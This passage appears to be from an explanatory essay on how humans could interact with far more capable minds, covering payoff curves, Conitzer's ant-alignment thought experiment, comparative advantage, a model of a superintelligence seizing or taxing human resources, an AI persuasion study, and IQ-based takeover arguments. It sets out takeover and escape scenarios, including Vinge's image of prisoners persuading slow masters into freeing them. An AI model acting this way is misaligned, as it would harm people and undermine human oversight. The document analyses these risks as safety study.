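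Even if the weaker party understands every option, the stronger one usually decides which options to offer. A surgeon who mentions two treatments out of ten has already made most of the decision. Wording also affects the choice. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Both patients and doctors chose surgery more often when told the chances of surviving than when told the equivalent chances of dying. Second opinions offer some protection, but if every available adviser is far more able than the patient, that protection depends on the advisers disagreeing with each other.

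### Where the size of the gap matters

The size of the gap in ability matters little for signalling and exchange. A chimpanzee's mind is closer to ours than a honeyguide's by almost any measure, yet people have a working partnership with wild honeyguides and nothing comparable with wild chimpanzees. Exchange depends on signals that both sides recognise and something worth swapping. Humans can use language to agree on entirely new terms, which no bird can do, and they don't lose that ability when the other party gets smarter. They could run out of things to sell, but that would depend on the price of alternatives rather than the gap in ability.

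Teaching depends on the gap between the learner and the lesson, which is different from the gap between the learner and the teacher. A Nobel laureate can teach a child to count. A more able teacher may know more lessons that are beyond the child, but can still teach the simpler ones and may be better at breaking hard ones into small steps. There might still be a threshold that no number of steps would get a human across.

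Checking a claim also requires some minimum ability, but not much. The checker must be able to follow a procedure, make random choices and keep them secret. Anyone who can do that gets the same protection however intelligent the mind making the claim is, as long as the claim is exact.

Deciding together is the form of interaction that suffers most as the gap in ability widens. The stronger party can consider more options, and more of the differences between them will be hard to explain, so the weaker party has to take more on trust. Even if humans are universal learners who could eventually understand every option, decisions often can't wait that long, as when a patient needs an operation this week and has no time to study medicine first.

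## What would follow for humans if the curve is steep at the top?

How much humans would have to take on trust from a stronger mind depends on the shape of the payoff curve above the human range. Nobody has measured that part of the curve for most tasks, but we can work out roughly what each shape would mean.

| Payoff curve above the human range | Predicting the stronger mind | Exchange | Influence | Time near parity |
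|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattens | Its results stay close to the best human results | Human work keeps much of its value | Skilled humans can nearly match it | Long, perhaps permanent |
| Runs straight | Past gains are a fair guide to future ones | Human work slowly loses ground | Its lead grows steadily | Many years |
| Steepens | Its success is easy to predict, but not how large it will be | Human work may soon be worth very little to it | A small lead in ability can decide a contest | Short |
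| Has a further threshold | Some of its results are beyond human imagination | Bargains cover only what both sides understand | Humans can't judge some of its arguments | None for tasks above the threshold |

The last column assumes that a machine's ability grows at a steady pace. Suppose the best humans make 100 inventions each, a machine is near parity while it makes between 50 and 200, and its ability grows by one unit a year. If each unit adds ten inventions, the machine spends 15 years near parity. If each unit doubles its inventions, it spends two years near parity. If the curve levels off at 150 inventions, it stays near parity permanently.

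A curve that flattens is reassuring only if it flattens near the human level, and *If Anyone Builds It* argues that there is no reason AI should stop there. A machine whose curve levelled off at 100,000 inventions would still be far ahead of humans.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people can't foresee what happens once minds smarter than their own drive progress. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first. They used to set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now they felt a nearby "opaque wall across the future". In a 1995 interview recorded by Elon University, he called things beyond that point "completely unknowable".

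In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) tries to prove something similar. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

This argument shows at most that nobody can predict all of a smarter mind's decisions. A beginner can still predict that Carlsen will recapture a queen. The argument also applies to small gaps, since a chess player rated 2600 can't predict every move of one rated 2700. People already live with this kind of unpredictability, so it doesn't mark a new threshold. Yampolskiy himself allows that forecasts of a superintelligence's actions could be better than random.

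We can often predict a result without predicting the steps. In the 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same next move for either, but he would still bet on Kasparov to win. With a lead of 250 rating points, Kasparov would expect to score about 81% of the points.

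Kasparov's result is predictable even when his individual moves are not, because he chooses them to bring it about. A reader quoted in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objected that coins are similar, since nobody can predict a single toss but about half of many tosses will be heads. However, one toss hardly affects the total for a thousand, while a single random move could lose Kasparov the game.

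This kind of prediction requires knowing what the stronger mind wants. The rules of chess define winning, but we have no comparable way to know the goals of an unfamiliar mind, and without knowing them, predicting that it will get what it wants isn't very useful. Knowing the result also doesn't give anyone control over it, just as Kasparov's opponents could expect to lose and still be unable to prevent it.

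Some predictions about a superintelligence don't depend on its exact goals. Yampolskiy quotes Bostrom's suggestions that a superintelligence would spread through space at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light, and that several competing ones would follow ordinary economic logic to some extent. He also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who points out that the laws of physics make some things impossible.

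In a mailing-list debate with the programmer Hal Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge made his claim more modest, saying only that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. Finney argued that even insects predict some human behaviour. Butterflies avoid large animals, which helps them escape people with nets, and cockroaches do well in human houses without understanding anything about the owners. So humans might be able to predict the parts of a superior mind's behaviour that matter to them.

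Finney is right that useful prediction doesn't require much understanding, but an animal that knows how to avoid the dangers it recognises can still be killed by one it doesn't. A butterfly's instincts, for example, are no help against insecticide or a farmer who ploughs up its meadow.

### Instructions from ants

Unimagined possibilities are also a problem for people who instruct a stronger mind. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow made humans serve their interests. He assumes that the humans obey, and asks what the ants should have told them to do. He describes the results in invented memoirs by the humans.

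In the first memoir, humans build bridges for their colony and kill anteaters with spears, the sorts of jobs an ant might want done. They have never studied disease, so when the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans carry on with their work. In the second, the humans can act more freely, but they ultimately want the satisfaction of killing anteaters, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms to keep up the supply. The ants could not have foreseen this, and no one could explain it to them afterwards.

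Several other arrangements avoid the farms but have problems of their own.

- Humans who may study the world, but may do only their usual jobs for the ants, identify the fungus that is killing them and do nothing about it.
- Humans who may only pass on information can tell ants where to find food, but can't explain infection.
- Humans who may take only actions that ants would recognise can lead a sick ant away from its colony, but can't use an antifungal.
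- Humans who may do anything except alter the ants' surroundings fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, which stay on Earth and never learn that other planets exist.

In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that understood the offer would no longer be much like an ant.

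If the ants give humans narrow instructions, they lose most of the benefits of human intelligence, but looser instructions allow things like anteater farms. The ants can't tell the good options from the bad ones in advance because they can't think about either.

Humans would have some advantages over the ants. They can give general instructions, such as "keep us healthy", that cover treatments nobody has thought of yet. They can also say "ask us before you do anything unusual", but being asked helps only if they can understand how the result would affect them, as the surgeon's patient can.

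Conitzer considers whether there is "not much further to go". In that case, a superintelligence might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. Humans could still contribute to decisions, with a lot of effort and help. He sees little reason to believe this, and mentions that people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. However, a theory can be baffling without being beyond human understanding. The ant story describes how a further threshold would affect human instructions, but it assumes that the threshold exists.

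### What comparative advantage guarantees

Trade requires less understanding than giving instructions, and comparative advantage can make it worthwhile even for a much better producer. Comparative advantage depends on how much of one good each side gives up to make another. If a machine is better than a person at both designing circuits and cleaning rooms, it can still gain by trading circuit designs for cleaning, provided it would give up more design work per room cleaned than the person would.

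| | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits designed in an hour | 1,000 | 1 |
| Rooms cleaned in an hour | 100 | 2 |
| Circuits given up to clean one room | 10 | 0.5 |

The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up ten circuit designs for each room it cleans. Suppose it gives the person five designs a room to do the cleaning instead. In an hour, the person cleans two rooms and receives ten designs, but could have made only one design in that time. The machine gives up ten designs for the two clean rooms instead of 20. Both would gain at any rate between half a design and ten designs a room.

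But a person can gain from this trade and still not earn enough to live on. The machine could clean those two rooms in 72 seconds, so it won't pay more for an hour of human work than 72 seconds of its own time is worth. If machine time is scarce and costs $1,000 an hour, the wage can be as high as $20. If machines are so cheap to copy and run that their time costs $1 an hour, the wage can't exceed two cents.

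The effect of better machines on wages therefore depends on which jobs the machines get better at. If the machine gets ten times better at circuits alone, it gives up 100 designs for each room it cleans, so it can offer the person more designs than before to do the cleaning. If it gets ten times better at both jobs, an hour of human cleaning saves it only seven seconds. Cleaners could benefit from a payoff curve that is steep for invention and flat for cleaning, at least until someone invents a better cleaning machine.

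Comparative advantage also assumes that both sides keep what they own. At five designs a room, an hour of trade saves the machine ten designs, or 36 seconds of work. If taking the person's land would save the machine an hour, it would gain as much as it would from 100 hours of trade. The theory doesn't explain why the machine should leave the land alone.

### When would a predator hold back?

Economists have studied why rulers and bandits sometimes take less than they could. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies this work to a superintelligence that does not care about human welfare, such as one that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc that humans own. The paper covers four situations, mostly in order of how bad the humans' position is.

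In the first, humans can punish theft. The superintelligence buys its zinc as long as punishing it would cost humans less than putting up with the theft. In the second, punishment is impossible, but there are several superintelligences, and humans can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. In the third, there is nowhere to go. In both of these cases the superintelligence may still take only part of the zinc each year, because humans who lose everything will leave or produce less. Thompson calls this skimming when humans can leave and taxation when they can't. It is better for the superintelligence than taking everything if:

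δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

Suppose a much smarter mind could take everything humans have, which would yield 100 tonnes of zinc this year and 10 tonnes in each later year, or tax them 40 tonnes every year. Its choice depends on its discount factor, the fraction of a tonne today that it considers equal in value to a tonne next year. It will choose the tax if that fraction is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a digital mind to be patient enough because it has no natural lifespan.

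In the fourth situation, the superintelligence has only one chance to take anything. Humans can protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the superintelligence wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. Thompson borrows this idea from research on how people in precolonial west central Africa traded with bandits. The arrangement works only if the superintelligence is patient enough that it would rather wait for zinc than ignore the humans.

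Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish the superintelligence nor leave, and it is also impatient. This usefully corrects the assumption that a powerful and selfish mind would always take everything immediately. But not all of the better outcomes are attractive. Thompson accepts that the model also covers slavery, in which a patient owner would feed and educate its slaves as far as that raised their output.

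The weakest point is the assumption that seizing everything lowers later income. Suppose the superintelligence could run the mines with its own machines and get 60 tonnes a year. Seizing everything would then give it 100 tonnes now and 60 each year after, while taxing would give it 40 every year. Seizing is better from the first year onwards, and a patient superintelligence has even more reason to do it. For taxing to be the better choice, the formula would require a δ of at least 60/40, or 1.5, but δ can't exceed 1.

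Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage. A superintelligence might prefer to use its computing power for interstellar engineering and leave zinc mining to humans. That is plausible while its time is scarce, but much less plausible if it can easily build simple machines for the mines. If it needs nothing from humans, Thompson suggests that they could pay it to limit the harm it does them, but then they would need something it wanted. The model therefore shows that humans could be safe while they remain useful, but a steep payoff curve puts their usefulness in doubt.

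### Talking can favour the stronger side

Humans and AI systems can talk to each other, unlike people and ants. But that also means an AI can try to change people's minds, whereas a human can't persuade an ant to leave its nest.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on AI persuasion, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with that of a chat unrelated to politics.

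| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, 43 of them spent eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost to the AI. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human.

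In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it only tied with the coached debaters. These limits also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive on average, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were very bad at telling which claims were false.

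The AI's advantage here seems to come more from speed than from quality, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". People might therefore be able to defend themselves by insisting on short, slow messages. The benefit of making more claims may also flatten out. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points, so if each tripling brings the same gain, another 4 points would take more than a hundred claims in one short conversation, and few people would read them all.

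After five to ten months, the AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so a trusted friend or doctor might do better than the debaters. Giving a pound to charity is also very different from giving up something important. Still, AI systems that are not superintelligent beat some of the best human debaters at changing people's minds.

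Vinge had worried about persuasion by a much faster mind. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One day for the masters would give the prisoners more than 2,700 years to plan. Within a few years of their own time, he thought, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free.

### Would 100 IQ points decide a conflict?

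According to the LessWrong post on IQ and computation, a side with a 100-point lead in IQ reliably wins a contest of its own choosing, so even an AI with an IQ of 250 could probably take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. At the post's estimate of 50 points a year, AI would gain 100 points in two years.

The post's figures show why 100 points might be enough. If the chance of solving a typical problem rises from 10% to 90% over 50 IQ points, then with a gap of 100 points there are problems that the smarter side solves about 99% of the time and the other side about 1% of the time. If the smarter side can make the whole outcome depend on such a problem, it will nearly always win.

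Humans start with the territory, the power stations and most of the weapons. An advantage in resources can outweigh an advantage in skill, as Joel Benjamin showed by winning a match against a chess engine that played without a knight. Numbers matter too. Someone with an IQ of 150 could easily outwit a person with an IQ of 50, but not necessarily a city of people with IQs of 100 who were determined to stop her.

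A 100-point lead might decide a contest between two minds with equal resources, but it is much less clear that it would decide a conflict with humanity. That outcome is more plausible if the AI already runs factories and networks on people's behalf, or can persuade people to hand them over. If the payoff curve is steep, humans' head start would also protect them for less time.

The same author is more hopeful about values, and thinks human morality will probably still make sense to a mind with an IQ of 250 or 300. Such a mind might be very good at finding loopholes in the letter of a law, but the author expects it to understand the spirit. Someone who knew how evolution shaped human morality might even find human values rather obvious.

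This seems right for familiar choices. A simpler mind is usually easier to understand than a more complicated one, and people know that ants like sugar. But the council in Conitzer's last memoir knows a lot about ants and still can't tell whether they would want to travel at nearly the speed of light. A superintelligence could understand human values as well as humans do and still face the same problem with options that humans have never had to apply their values to.

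### Being able to deal and having a reason to

Understanding someone's values doesn't give anyone a reason to respect those values. Con artists often understand their victims very well. A developer can explain an eviction clearly to a tenant and still evict her. A vet may work all night to save a cat's life without being able to explain anything to it. Being able to talk to humans, trade with them or understand their wishes therefore doesn't determine whether a much smarter mind would bother to do so.

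A much smarter mind might deal with humans because they are useful to it, because they could harm it, or because it cares about them. A steep payoff curve tends to weaken the first two reasons, since the smarter mind could more easily replace human work and resist human sanctions. The steepness has no direct effect on the third reason. Parents, for example, look after babies who produce nothing and couldn't punish them for neglect.

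Some people hope that greater intelligence would itself bring concern for others. Conitzer notes that if there are facts about right and wrong, a superintelligence would probably be better than humans at discovering them. But it would also have to be inclined to act on them, and he points out that the right action might not be good for humans.

Vinge mentions another possible reason, a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he attributes to the statistician I. J. Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." A superintelligence might follow it in case it met a stronger mind. But this would benefit it only if the stronger mind could find out how it had behaved and chose to treat it accordingly. Vinge liked the rule, but admitted that the payoff was hard to put into words and that most of his friends didn't believe in it.
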